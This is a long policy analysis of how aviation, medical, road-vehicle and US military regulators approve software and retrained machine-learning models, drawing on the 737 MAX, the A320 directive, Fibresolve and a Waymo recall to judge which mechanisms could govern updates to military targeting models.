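They first carry out a change impact analysis, which traces the warning requirement to one function and four tests. The FAA's 2003 order on software approval, Order 8110.49, also directed engineers to examine factors such as memory, processing time, data flow, development tools and what the pilots would notice. If the sensor and computer already take up to 1.6 seconds, the extra half-second of processing can bring the total to 2.1 seconds and break the two-second requirement, even though the new code contains no mistake.

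The company then classifies the change. Under both American and European rules, a minor change has no appreciable effect on the aircraft's weight, strength, reliability, operation or other characteristics that affect its airworthiness. Every other change is major. EASA's guidance also treats a change to Level A or B software as major if a failure could have at least a major effect, unless the change only alters a parameter within a range that engineers have already verified. So if the pressure warning is Level B, adding the delay is a major change. If the old software had an adjustable delay, and engineers had verified every setting from zero to one second, changing it to half a second could be minor.

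Testers rerun the four linked tests, add one for the false reading, and repeat any tests of functions that share data or processing time with the warning. This is regression testing, and engineers use the trace to justify skipping the other tests. The new version gets its own part number and configuration record. In Europe, a company with EASA's approval as a design organisation can approve a minor change itself, while a major change normally goes to EASA. In the US, a manufacturer can approve a minor change before submitting any data to the FAA if it uses a method the FAA has accepted. For a major change, it must show compliance before the change is approved.

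A technician then connects a loading device to the aircraft and transfers the approved file, and the aircraft's computer checks for transmission errors. The technician confirms that the part number is approved for that aircraft and signs the maintenance record. If a regulator decides that the old version is unsafe, it can make the change compulsory by issuing an airworthiness directive.

### The 737 MAX and an outdated safety assessment

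This process depends on the original judgement of what a failure would do. On the 737 MAX, Boeing expanded the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) without properly revising that judgement. This software function pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing first designed it for unusual manoeuvres at high speed and let it move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016 the company extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

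The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents detailing the revision. FAA flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers said they did not. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and several foreign regulators, had found in 2019 that Boeing did not consistently update its hazard and safety assessments. Boeing's certification documents also never presented MCAS as a complete function, which made the effect of the change hard to recognise.

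Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, two categories below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter it. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the sensor fault together with the alerts that the fault would trigger. In crashes in October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a single sensor activated MCAS repeatedly, and 346 people died.

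More regression testing against the same requirements would probably not have helped, since the software largely did what Boeing had specified. The specification gave one sensor too much power over the aircraft. A targeting system can also gain more influence over decisions without any change to its files. Suppose a board approves a vehicle-recognition model to point a camera, and a headquarters later feeds its detections straight into a ranked target list. The weights, hash and test scores stay the same, but a false alarm can now do far more harm. Configuration control would not catch this, so a new use needs its own hazard assessment.

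### The A320 order

The second case involved a software version that had already been approved. In October 2025 an Airbus A320 pitched down without a command from its pilots. In an emergency directive on 28 November, EASA identified a malfunction in the computer that controls the elevators and ailerons as a possible contributor. It warned that, in the worst case, an unwanted elevator movement could put more load on the aircraft than its structure can bear. Airbus said that intense solar radiation might corrupt data in the computer and that about 6,000 aircraft might need attention.

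The directive required operators to replace computers running the affected software standard, L104, with serviceable ones before the next flight, but allowed a few flights without passengers to reach a maintenance base. For most aircraft, this meant reloading an earlier standard, L103+. According to Airbus, fewer than 100 aircraft were still waiting for the fix by 1 December.

Part numbers made that speed possible. Operators could tell which aircraft carried L104, and they could load L103+, an approved version, without designing anything new. The case is weaker evidence about testing, because the directive rested on a preliminary assessment and does not establish what L104's testers could have done to find the fault beforehand.

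### Why retraining breaks the trace

A neural network breaks the trace between requirement and code. The code that runs it is fairly easy to follow, since it mostly multiplies and adds, but the behaviour comes from the weights. A developer can trace a requirement such as "recognise ambulances" only to the weights file as a whole. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds the existing standards insufficient for the same basic reason, describing a shift from development driven by requirements to development driven by data.

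Test coverage also loses its meaning for neural networks. In ordinary software, full coverage at least shows that the tests have reached every statement. But Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test case can achieve 100% coverage. A targeting network could therefore reach full coverage with one photograph of a tank, without ever having processed an image of an ambulance.

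In the pressure-warning example, engineers could use the trace to identify which tests to skip. After a model is retrained, they have no comparable reason to skip any test of its behaviour. FAA rules for separately approved equipment define a major change as one that needs a substantially complete new investigation of compliance. The manufacturer must then apply for a new authorisation. Retraining a whole network seems to meet that definition.

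The European guidance is less clear about retraining, because its strict test applies to Levels A and B, where EASA does not yet accept machine learning. For Level C code, the test is whether the change is deep, and retraining the whole network presumably is. At Level D, none of these software tests applies, and the company would have to rely on the general definition of a minor change. The exception for parameters would suit a detection threshold that crews move between 0.4 and 0.6 after testers have checked that range. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' method extends the same idea to retraining by certifying a region of weights. It is unclear whether a regulator would accept this, since the region guarantees only average accuracy.

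### Learning assurance in Europe

EASA's answer to the broken trace is learning assurance. The developer traces requirements to data, data to a training run, and the training run to the file on the aircraft. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for three aerospace manufacturers, EASA's guidance papers ask a developer to:

1. define the conditions in which the model will operate and the performance it needs
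2. show that the data are complete, accurate, correctly labelled and suited to those conditions
3. train the model offline and document how each version was produced
4. test it on independent data and put a numerical bound on how well its results will generalise to new inputs
5. show that converting it for the aircraft's computer has not degraded its behaviour
6. verify it as part of the complete system

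Developers have to repeat some of this work even if they do not change the weights. A change to the aircraft's computer or the development environment requires an impact analysis, and the earlier certification does not automatically carry over. This rule is also sensible for targeting models, because Chandrasekaran and colleagues reported differences between software frameworks.

The new trace is useful but less precise than the old one. If a model misses ambulances in snow, an auditor can find from the records that its training data had no examples with snow. Testers still have to run both versions of a retrained model to learn which ambulances the new version will miss that the previous one detected, because the auditor cannot tell this from the records.

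EASA initially accepts only offline supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples before release, and excludes software Levels A and B. It also sorts AI systems by how much they do without a person. Level 1 systems assist people, Level 2 systems act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention. These AI levels are separate from the software levels, since a system that only advises a pilot can still cause serious harm if the pilot follows bad advice.

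EASA is turning its guidance into rules. It published its proposal on AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reports that the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and includes unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA said the proposal limits how critical a function may be and prevents adaptive or continuous learning in safety-related systems.

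None of this is binding yet. Consultation closed in March 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA had still not published its responses in September. A second proposal is to connect the general framework to existing aviation rules. In June, EASA released a draft third issue of its guidance, which it says adds Level 3 systems and reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and reward (EASA, 2026). In a paper for a September conference, EASA (2026) acknowledged that AI systems may be sensitive to model updates and listed change management among the evidence authorities should consider, but it set out no procedure for approving a retrained model.

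### The American roadmap and the draft standard

The FAA has started from individual applications. Its 2024 roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting in operation. The FAA plans to approve only fixed models at first, starting with low-criticality functions. When existing methods don't fit, the FAA and the applicant agree on a special method for showing compliance and record it in an issue paper.

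Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one such agreement, reached with Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer. Collins replaced a computationally heavy algorithm with a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the function is Level D. Collins supplied details of the network's operating conditions, training data and test results. The network had to meet all the normal requirements, even though it was only one part of a larger program.

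This is a real precedent, but a targeting developer could easily overrate it. The older altitude algorithm presumably gave Collins a correct answer for any flight it wanted to test. A developer of a vehicle recogniser has no such algorithm and needs people to establish what each vehicle was. A pilot can also ignore a poor altitude recommendation with little consequence, whereas an operator may have only seconds to question a target label.

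Both regulators have been working with industry on a common standard, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and the engineering society SAE International calls ARP6983. It would sit between the standards for whole aircraft systems and DO-178C, and cover the data, training and verification of a machine learning component. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the seventh draft, describes a first issue limited to supervised offline learning and software up to Level C, so developers could not use it where the hazard assessment calls for Level A or B.

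| | Frozen model | Learning in service | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's guidance and proposal | Accepted at first only below Level B | Excluded from safety-related systems | Developer traces the new version to its data and training |
| FAA's roadmap | The subject of the first approvals | Left for later | No special route; case-by-case agreement where existing methods do not fit |
| Draft ED-324/ARP6983 | Supervised learning up to Level C | Excluded | Like any deployed model, either qualifies as correct software or does not |

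As these sources describe them, none of the three offers a faster route for routine retraining. All of them allow a developer to retrain a model offline and apply for approval of the result, and the Navy would have to do the same with its mine-hunting models under civil rules.

The FAA has objected that the draft standard puts too much weight on the development process and too little on the resulting model. It wants applicants to set requirements for properties of the trained model, such as its expected error, its sensitivity to small input changes and the completeness of its data, and then show that the deployed system meets them. D'Amour and colleagues found differences between models from the same training procedure, which supports the objection. Measurements of version 12 therefore do not carry over to version 13, even if the same good process produced both.

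The standard, ED-324, is late. In August 2025 the committee was aiming for publication in June 2026 and was still working through about 1,800 comments from SAE's first ballot. EUROCAE opened its own consultation that month, with a mid-September deadline (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). EUROCAE's annual report, published in June 2026, still listed ED-324 as under development (EUROCAE, 2026). The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. As of early October 2026, it still appears to be unpublished. Supporting information, worked use cases and a study of reinforcement learning are due in June 2027.

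### A 30% trigger for recertification

An approved model also needs rules for when its approval expires. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) proposes such rules for a system closely related to targeting. The system, a case study called Air Sight, uses a frozen model to recognise military and civilian vehicles from reconnaissance aircraft. The paper treats it as Level D because a failure would have only a minor effect on the aircraft.

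They would certify the system again after any of four events:

- its accuracy in operation falls below the required level
- the distribution of the dataset, or the model's architecture, changes by more than 30%
- it gets a new mission or new operating conditions
- engineers change how it handles uncertainty, for instance by revising a confidence threshold

Most of these are reasonable, but the 30% figure is much harder to defend. Sridhar and colleagues give no reason for choosing it, and they apply it both to shifts in the dataset and to shifts in the model's predictions. Neither directly measures how many more vehicles the model gets wrong. In their trial, they added random noise to the images, and the model missed a quarter of the vehicles. They concluded that no recertification was necessary because the model's predictions had drifted by less than 30%.

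The earlier ambulance example would also fall below the dataset limit. Version 13 added 2,600 images to 84,000, a change of about 3%, yet it produced 70 negative flips and undermined several claims in the safety argument. Its new class might still count as a new mission under another trigger.

A defensible trigger would start from the number of errors that users can accept. Suppose a model gets 5% of images wrong in familiar conditions, and the limit is 6%. If a share q of its images now comes from unfamiliar conditions, where its error rate is e, then

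overall error = 5% × (1 − q) + e × q

If e is 8%, the model reaches the limit when a third of the images are unfamiliar, so a 30% trigger would be about right. If e is 75%, as in Simpson's account of the missile recogniser, the model reaches the limit when only 1.4% are unfamiliar, and at 30% it would get about one image in four wrong. The right trigger therefore depends on e, which testers can estimate only by labelling some images from the new conditions. They can then base the decision on the measured errors, so a dataset percentage is useful mainly as an early warning to start labelling.

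The study's overall score has a similar weakness. Air Sight scored 74.7 out of 100, or "moderate assurance", although it had no structured process for updates after certification. Configuration management makes up only 15% of the total, so a system that scored zero on it would still get about 65, which counts as "limited" rather than "insufficient" assurance. DO-178C requires configuration management even at Level D, and good test results cannot make up for its absence. Sridhar and colleagues present their work as a first step, and a military buyer should not adopt its numbers as they stand.

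### What targeting can borrow

Armed forces could adopt much of civil aviation's process for software changes with little modification. Impact analysis, part numbers, independent approval and controlled loading work for a weights file as they do for other software. The A320 order is a good reason to keep an approved earlier version ready to load, and the 737 MAX is a good reason to repeat the hazard assessment whenever a function gains authority.

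Aviation's way of rating consequences is harder to transfer to targeting. Its categories mainly concern harm to the aircraft and the people on board. Air Sight could mistake an ambulance for a personnel carrier without affecting the aircraft carrying it, and it would remain Level D even if the error contributed to an attack on the ambulance. Sridhar and colleagues acknowledge that Air Sight's output may influence tactical decisions. A targeting authority would also have to rate the harm to people on the ground, which could put the same model at a level where neither EASA nor the draft standard yet accepts machine learning.

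Civil safety standards also assume that nobody is adapting their behaviour to defeat the certified function. Aviation deals with attackers mostly under separate rules. The EU's Part-IS regulations require design organisations, airlines and others to manage information-security risks that could affect safety (Akyurek, 2026, *Civil Aviation Cybersecurity*). The first issue of ED-324 leaves out information security, although its committee has set up a group to study it. Information-security rules may protect the model file and the networks around it, but they do little about an enemy who changes what the camera records without touching the computer. Sridhar and colleagues tested blur, noise and partly hidden vehicles, but not deliberate deception.

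A million safe flight hours are good evidence about the next million in similar conditions, because storms and solar radiation do not change in response to an aircraft's software. But a month of successful detections by a targeting model gives an opponent a reason to disguise its launchers, and the model's error rate may then rise even though its software and approval are unchanged. A military approval therefore needs to require testers to repeat the relevant tests when the opponent's equipment or tactics change, even if no one has updated the model, a condition that civil aviation has had little reason to include.

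## How medicine and road transport approve software changes

American medical regulation gives a retrained model a faster route to approval, which none of the aviation rules does. A manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a set of future changes, together with the tests each must pass, and then make those changes without applying again. Road regulators leave more to the manufacturer. In Europe and Japan, an authority audits how a carmaker handles updates and approves the most important ones. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator acts when something goes wrong.

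### Approving changes before anyone makes them

FDA generally requires a new filing when a manufacturer changes a device already on sale, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. A company that retrained a model four times a year could need four filings. FDA proposed the predetermined change control plan in 2019 to avoid such repeated filings, and Congress added it to the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* in 2022.

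Under the statute, FDA may approve a plan only if the device is safe and effective without any of the planned changes. It may also require minimum performance for each change, and notification if the device does not work as intended under the plan. A manufacturer can get a device cleared by comparing it with a similar existing device, called a predicate, but only the version that FDA originally reviewed can be a predicate. Otherwise a competitor could get a device cleared by matching an update that FDA had never examined, and small losses could build up from one product to the next.

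The details are in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The current edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps the same three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes and the performance expected from each.
- The modification protocol sets out how the company will manage data, retrain the model, test it and release it, with pass marks fixed in advance.
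- The impact assessment gives the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

FDA expects test data that the developers never used for training or tuning, generally from different hospitals. It also expects manufacturers to tell users on the label that the device has a plan and that updates may change its performance. The guidance covers automatic changes as well as manual ones, so it is more open to learning in service than EASA's proposal for aviation.

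In a 2024 draft for medical devices in general, quoted in King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices*, FDA asked that a plan contain a few specific changes that the company can verify and validate, rather than everything it might do. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* points out that a plan does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning, new intended uses or unrestricted model replacement. Changes too small to need a filing don't belong in a plan either, and the company only has to document them.

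Suppose a plan requires a retrained model to find 90% of tumours, but it finds only 88%. The company can keep the old version in service, because FDA does not treat a decision to skip a planned change as a deviation. Releasing the new version would be a deviation, and a significant change outside the plan probably needs a new application. The company cannot lower the pass mark to 87% until FDA authorises a revised plan. If the company deviates anyway, its device generally becomes legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction.

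If the new version passes, the company records the result in its quality system and releases it. FDA does not review the result before release, so the safeguard depends on how good the pass marks and the test data are.

### Fibresolve

Fibresolve, an authorised device from the California company Imvaria, has already been updated under its plan. It analyses CT scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring of the lungs with no known cause, and reports either "suggestive of IPF" or "inconclusive". Specialists combine this result with other evidence before making a diagnosis.

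FDA authorised the original version with reservations. The study's experts applied strict diagnostic criteria, so they found few cases but raised few false alarms. Imvaria compared the device's sensitivity (the share of IPF cases it found) with the experts' result, but its specificity (the share of other cases it correctly left alone) with a fixed 80%. FDA objected in its *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve* that both comparisons favoured the device. The scans also dated from 2005 to 2018 and might not represent modern equipment. FDA found a "small probable benefit" and required a further study with modern scans after the device went on sale.

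The plan came in a later application, which FDA's database lists as received on 30 June 2025 and cleared on 7 November. FDA (2025) lists three permitted changes: a new model architecture, new training data, and extra inputs such as age, sex and lung-function results. For each change, Imvaria must compare the new version with the previous one, using the statistical standards from the original authorisation.

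The published summary lists the same risk for all three changes, that the model could lose clinical performance or the ability to generalise. It also lists the same remedy, which is to run the model on the test set and test the code. But an extra input adds other risks, such as a clinic entering the wrong lung-function value. The full plan may address this, but a hospital cannot tell from the summary.

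Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, report the first update. (They date the plan to the original authorisation, but FDA's records show that it came in 2025.) Version 2 combines the old model with a new one that also uses age, sex and lung capacity. If any of these is missing, the software falls back on version 1. The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients as before. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

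| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| IPF cases found, of 83 | 34 | 37 |
| Other cases correctly left alone, of 217 | 188 | 191 |
| All "suggestive of IPF" results | 63 | 63 |

The versions disagreed on ten patients. Since version 2 was right on six more patients, it must have corrected eight errors and introduced two negative flips. The paper gives p = 1.00 for a McNemar test, but that test appears to compare how often each version reported IPF, which was 63 times for both. The same test applied to right and wrong answers gives a p-value of about 0.11. The improvement may be real, but ten disagreements are too few to establish it.

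To pass, version 2 had to show that any loss was smaller than ten percentage points. It passed comfortably, as the lower end of the confidence interval for sensitivity was a loss of 1.2 points. But the margin is generous. Version 1 found 41% of IPF cases, so a ten-point loss would mean missing about a quarter of the patients it used to find. With the same margin and a large enough test, a vehicle recogniser could fall from finding 96% of ambulances to 88% and still pass. The protocol also requires the original study's fixed minimums, which the paper gives as a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. These limit gradual decline, although 30% is well below version 1's 41%.

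The bigger weakness is the test data. FDA had questioned whether scans from 2005 to 2018 represented current practice, and Imvaria tested the update on the same scans. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues, who include the company's chief executive, acknowledge that this was not a new independent study. The test is good evidence that version 2 behaves much like version 1 on those patients, but it provides little evidence of how either version would perform on a new scanner.

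The update also made two of the permitted changes at once, a new architecture and new inputs, so the comparison cannot show which one helped. Detection did not improve in the hardest cases, patients whose lung capacity was still good, where both versions found only 11.8% of IPF cases.

### How many plans exist, and how good they are

Few manufacturers use predetermined change control plans. In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) studied 794 AI-enabled devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had a plan, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Dabek and colleagues called this a possible missed opportunity and said the barriers remain unidentified.

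*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports a much higher share, with plans for 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%). That one-year count is about two-thirds of the other study's three-year total, so the two studies probably selected devices or identified plans differently. Most devices in both studies had no plan.

Dabek and colleagues also checked whether the public record of each plan included a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users. They found all four for 72% of plans. That figure measures how complete the published summaries are, and a plan with weak tests can still have a complete summary. Fibresolve's summary has a list, a protocol and an impact assessment, but omits the ten-point margin. Neither study measured whether updates made under a plan caused more or fewer errors than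 updates that FDA reviewed individually, which is what a targeting authority would most want to know.

FDA's original authorisation does not guarantee a sound starting point either. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) covers 950 AI devices authorised up to November 2024. Sixty of them had recalls, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, according to the American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement. A plan that requires each update to be about as good as the last version may preserve an undetected fault of this kind.

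Other countries are nevertheless likely to adopt similar plans. Al-Faruque (2026), in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, reports that in August an international forum of medical regulators finalised a document on how to adopt them.

### Planned changes in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a similar but shorter provision. A provider of a high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment, the Act's form of certification, after a "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn after they go on sale, a change does not count as a substantial modification if the provider defined it at the first assessment and recorded it in the technical documentation.

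The EU AI Act does not state how precisely a provider must define planned changes. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* identifies this as an open question and adds that "substantial modification" has no direct equivalent in the EU's rules for medical devices. An update could therefore count as planned under the Act but still need review under the device rules. These duties do not yet apply to medical devices, so no cases have settled the point.

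The Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A vehicle recogniser made only for army targeting is outside it, even if the army buys it from a civilian company. If the company also sold the recogniser to a border police force, that use could fall within the Act, and the company might then need a list of planned changes for the police but not for the army.

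### UN Regulation 156

Countries that apply UN vehicle regulations, including the EU members, Britain and Japan, use type approval. Before a new model of car goes on sale, an authority has it tested against separate regulations for braking, steering and so on, and approves the type. Wireless updates created a problem, because a carmaker could change the steering software the day after the authority approved the steering. UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, sets out how carmakers must handle such changes.

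The carmaker first needs a software update management system, which is a set of procedures for identifying every software version, finding the vehicles that should receive an update, checking that it suits their hardware, and keeping records. The authority audits these procedures and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. If an installation fails, the vehicle must be able to return to its previous software or enter a safe state.

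Suppose a carmaker retrains the camera model that detects pedestrians for automatic emergency braking. Its engineers list the approved systems that use the model and check whether the update changes any function or value on which an approval depends. They must also check whether it gives the car a new function. If they conclude that no approval is affected, the company records its reasons and releases the update. If one is affected, the company goes back to the authority, which can extend the approval or require a new one. Aviation divides changes into minor and major in much the same way.

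The regulation provides for an identifier, the RXSWIN, that shows which approved software a car carries. The X stands for the number of a UN regulation, so the identifier for software relevant to the steering approval under Regulation 79 is R79SWIN. An inspector can read it through the car's diagnostic port. The carmaker has to change the identifier only when an update leads to an extended or new approval, so two cars with the same identifier may carry different files. The carmaker's register has to link each identifier to the exact software versions and to data for checking their integrity, such as hashes.

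For a neural network, the difficult step is deciding whether an update affects an approval. Approval tests for emergency braking use a limited set of situations on a test track. A retrained detector could pass all of them but no longer recognise a child partly hidden by an umbrella. An engineer who checks only whether the car would still pass may conclude in good faith that the approval is unaffected. Regulation 156 ensures that someone assesses whether the update affects the approval and records the answer, but it sets no limit on negative flips.

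### Recalls in the United States

American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. Those standards mostly cover equipment such as brakes and lights, and contain little about how automated-driving software should behave in traffic. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve software updates before release. A company that decides a vehicle has a safety defect must notify NHTSA within five working days and fix the defect free of charge. NHTSA can also investigate and order a recall. A software recall may be carried out through a wireless update.

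In December 2025 the driverless-taxi company Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles because they might drive past a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing. A video from Atlanta had shown one doing so in September, and NHTSA opened an investigation in October. The school district in Austin, Texas, whose buses carry cameras, counted 19 illegal passes during the school year. Waymo had updated its fleet with the fix by 17 November, before the formal recall.

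Waymo publicly defended itself by saying that nobody had been hurt in these incidents and that its vehicles had twelve times fewer crashes injuring pedestrians than human drivers. Both claims may well be true, but neither measures how often the new software illegally passes a stopped bus. A direct test would compare that rate before and after the update. By the rule of three, 3,000 encounters with stopped buses without an illegal pass would show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. A large fleet could collect that many encounters fairly quickly.

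The Austin district said that five of the passes happened in November, after Waymo had told it that earlier updates had fixed the problem. More passes followed the recall, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own inquiry in January 2026. The case shows that a company can change a whole fleet quickly, but that deploying a fix is not evidence that it works.

International rules may soon require more evidence before release. In January 2026 a UN working party approved a draft global regulation on automated driving and sent it to the forum that adopts vehicle rules to consider in June. The draft would require a safety case, an audit of the company's safety management and reports from vehicles in service. If adopted in June, it could not become binding before about the end of 2026, because the underlying treaty gives countries six months to object.

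### Who approves, when and on what evidence

| | US medical plan | UN Regulation 156 | US vehicle recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | FDA approves the plan; the manufacturer judges each update | The authority audits procedures and approves updates that affect an approval; the carmaker decides which ones do | The carmaker, unless NHTSA orders a recall |
| When | Before the first planned change | Before sale, and again before an update that affects an approval | After release, once someone finds a defect |
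| Evidence | Tests and pass marks fixed in advance | Impact assessment and version register, with new tests where needed | Incident reports and the company's account of its fix |
| Speed | 130 days for Fibresolve's plan, then no wait for FDA | No outside wait if no approval is affected | About eight weeks from the Atlanta video to the fleet update |

A plan saves time only from the second update onward, because FDA first has to review the plan itself. It therefore suits a product with a predictable series of changes. FDA took just over four months to review Fibresolve's plan. Approving the original application took 18 months, going by the dates in RegDataLab's *510(k) DEN220040*, but that was for a new kind of device.

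The recall system delays release the least, but it leaves the public exposed to a fault until someone notices it. Regulation 156 falls between the recall system and the medical plan. It can be as quick as self-certification if the carmaker finds that the update affects no approval, so a company in a hurry has some incentive to reach that conclusion. The medical plan reduces that incentive by setting the pass marks before anyone knows how the new version will perform.

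### Using these mechanisms for targeting

For the reconnaissance drones in the earlier example, an authority could use a plan like Fibresolve's to approve in advance further training on the existing twelve vehicle classes, threshold changes between 0.4 and 0.6, and compression for a known flight computer. Each change would have its own tests and limit on lost ambulances. Version 13 would fall outside the plan because it adds a class for armoured ambulances.

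The authority could foresee this case and approve a procedure in advance for adding protected vehicles. Each such update would still need the full set of tests on the old classes, even though its purpose is to prevent attacks. Version 13 added a protected class but also stopped recognising two ordinary ambulances.

All these mechanisms depend on finding out whether past decisions were correct. In the Fibresolve study, doctors had surgical tissue from 94.7% of patients, and Austin's buses had cameras. A force that strikes a vehicle may never learn what it was, because the wreck may lie in enemy territory or too little of it may remain. The wrecks it can examine may also be a poor sample, since those near friendly lines may differ from those further away. Vehicles that the model failed to flag are even less likely to be checked.

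It can also take too long to establish the truth. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues note that the median patient waited 213 days from first assessment to final diagnosis. If establishing the facts about strikes took that long and developers kept to a six-day update cycle, a recall system would withdraw models that no drone still carried, and nobody would know whether the newer models had the same fault.

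Errors in targeting are also harder to report. Doctors and school districts can complain to a regulator that does not make the product. People near a strike may have no safe way to report an error, and an enemy has reasons to report false ones. A military authority would have to look for errors itself, for instance by giving independent analysts a sample of detections, including some that nobody acted on. Otherwise, a recall system for targeting models would mostly record the errors that became public.

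Like the aviation rules, these civil rules did not have to deal with an enemy who adapts. An opponent can repaint vehicles or mount launchers on civilian trucks within days, and the developer may then need a change that no plan lists. If amending the plan took as long as clearing Fibresolve's plan did, crews would wait four months for the change.

A targeting system also can't be relied on to meet the statute's condition that the device be safe without any change. When a medical update misses its pass marks, the company can leave the old version running, because patients' lungs are much the same as before. When a targeting update fails after the enemy has changed its vehicles, the old version may be unsafe too. A military plan would therefore also need to tell crews what to do when no approved version suits the conditions. They might use the model only to point a camera, with people identifying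 every vehicle, until testers have enough images of the new vehicles to judge a replacement.

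## Military rules on retesting a changed weapon system

American military rules, unlike those for civil aviation, cover changes in a system's surroundings as well as in the system itself. *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires the armed service that owns a weapon to watch for both kinds of change and arrange more testing when either makes the earlier results doubtful. Testers must also try the weapon against opponents who adapt and use realistic countermeasures. The directive is much vaguer about how much testing a retrained model needs, and in 2026 the Pentagon's leaders pushed for faster approvals.

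### Which systems the directive covers

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous system may find, identify and rank possible targets, but it attacks only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. A missile that searches an area for any tank of one model and picks one itself would therefore normally be autonomous, even if an operator chose the model.

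The testing rules apply to both kinds of weapon, but not to unarmed platforms or to systems that are not weapons. The directive therefore does not cover the reconnaissance drones in the earlier example or unarmed mine-hunting vehicles. It would apply if an army loaded the reconnaissance drones' vehicle-recognition model onto an armed drone. It probably does not cover headquarters software that ranks targets, although the software's output may determine what a force attacks.

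### Operating states and transitions

After a weapon's initial operational testing, any further change needs "appropriate" verification and testing to ensure that critical safety features have not degraded. Testers must use automated tools such as simulation wherever feasible, and must also look for new operating states.

An operating state is a variable, or a set of variables, that reflects the system's status. The state transition matrix shows which states can follow which. Suppose a gun defends an air base against drones. It searches the sky, tracks any object that its model labels a drone, and asks an operator for approval to fire. Its matrix might look like this:

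| From | To safe | To search | To track | To await approval | To fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | – | Yes | No | No | No |
| Search | Yes | – | Yes | No | No |
| Track | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | No |
| Await approval | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Fire | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | – |

One proposed update adds a swarm state, in which the gun tracks several drones at once. The new state adds a row and a column to the matrix and needs its own tests, such as whether the gun confuses two drones that cross paths.

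Another update lets the gun go straight from tracking to firing if a drone comes within 300 metres. The states stay the same, but one cell in the matrix changes from "no" to "yes". Under the directive, a change to the matrix may require a new operational test of the whole system. A new test makes sense here because the gun can now fire before an operator looks at the target.

A third update retrains the model to recognise a new type of drone. It doesn't change any state or any cell in the matrix, but it may have the widest effect. The gun starts tracking whenever the model classifies something as a drone, so if the new version misclassifies gulls as drones, the gun will track them, and will also shoot at them if the 300-metre update is installed.

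Retraining therefore seems to fall only under the general duty to test any further change. The directive does not define "appropriate" or "critical safety features", the two terms that determine how much testing is required. A cease-fire button is clearly a safety feature, but the ability to tell an ambulance from a personnel carrier could count as either a safety feature or ordinary performance.

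The broader reading is more convincing because the directive requires the owner to arrange more tests when a change casts doubt on the system's ability to avoid an unintended engagement. It defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. But a programme office in a hurry could choose the narrower reading, test the button and release the model. The department could close this gap by treating the model version as part of the operating state. Each retrained version would then be a revised state and need its own tests.

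The directive also requires tests of an AI-enabled weapon to confirm that its algorithms can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". For weapons that need senior approval, officials must verify before fielding that engineers can correct unintended behaviour in good time. The directive gives no figure for "rapidly". A useful demonstration would time the whole cycle, from the first report of a fault to a tested and approved version on the weapon.

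### When a changed weapon needs a new senior review

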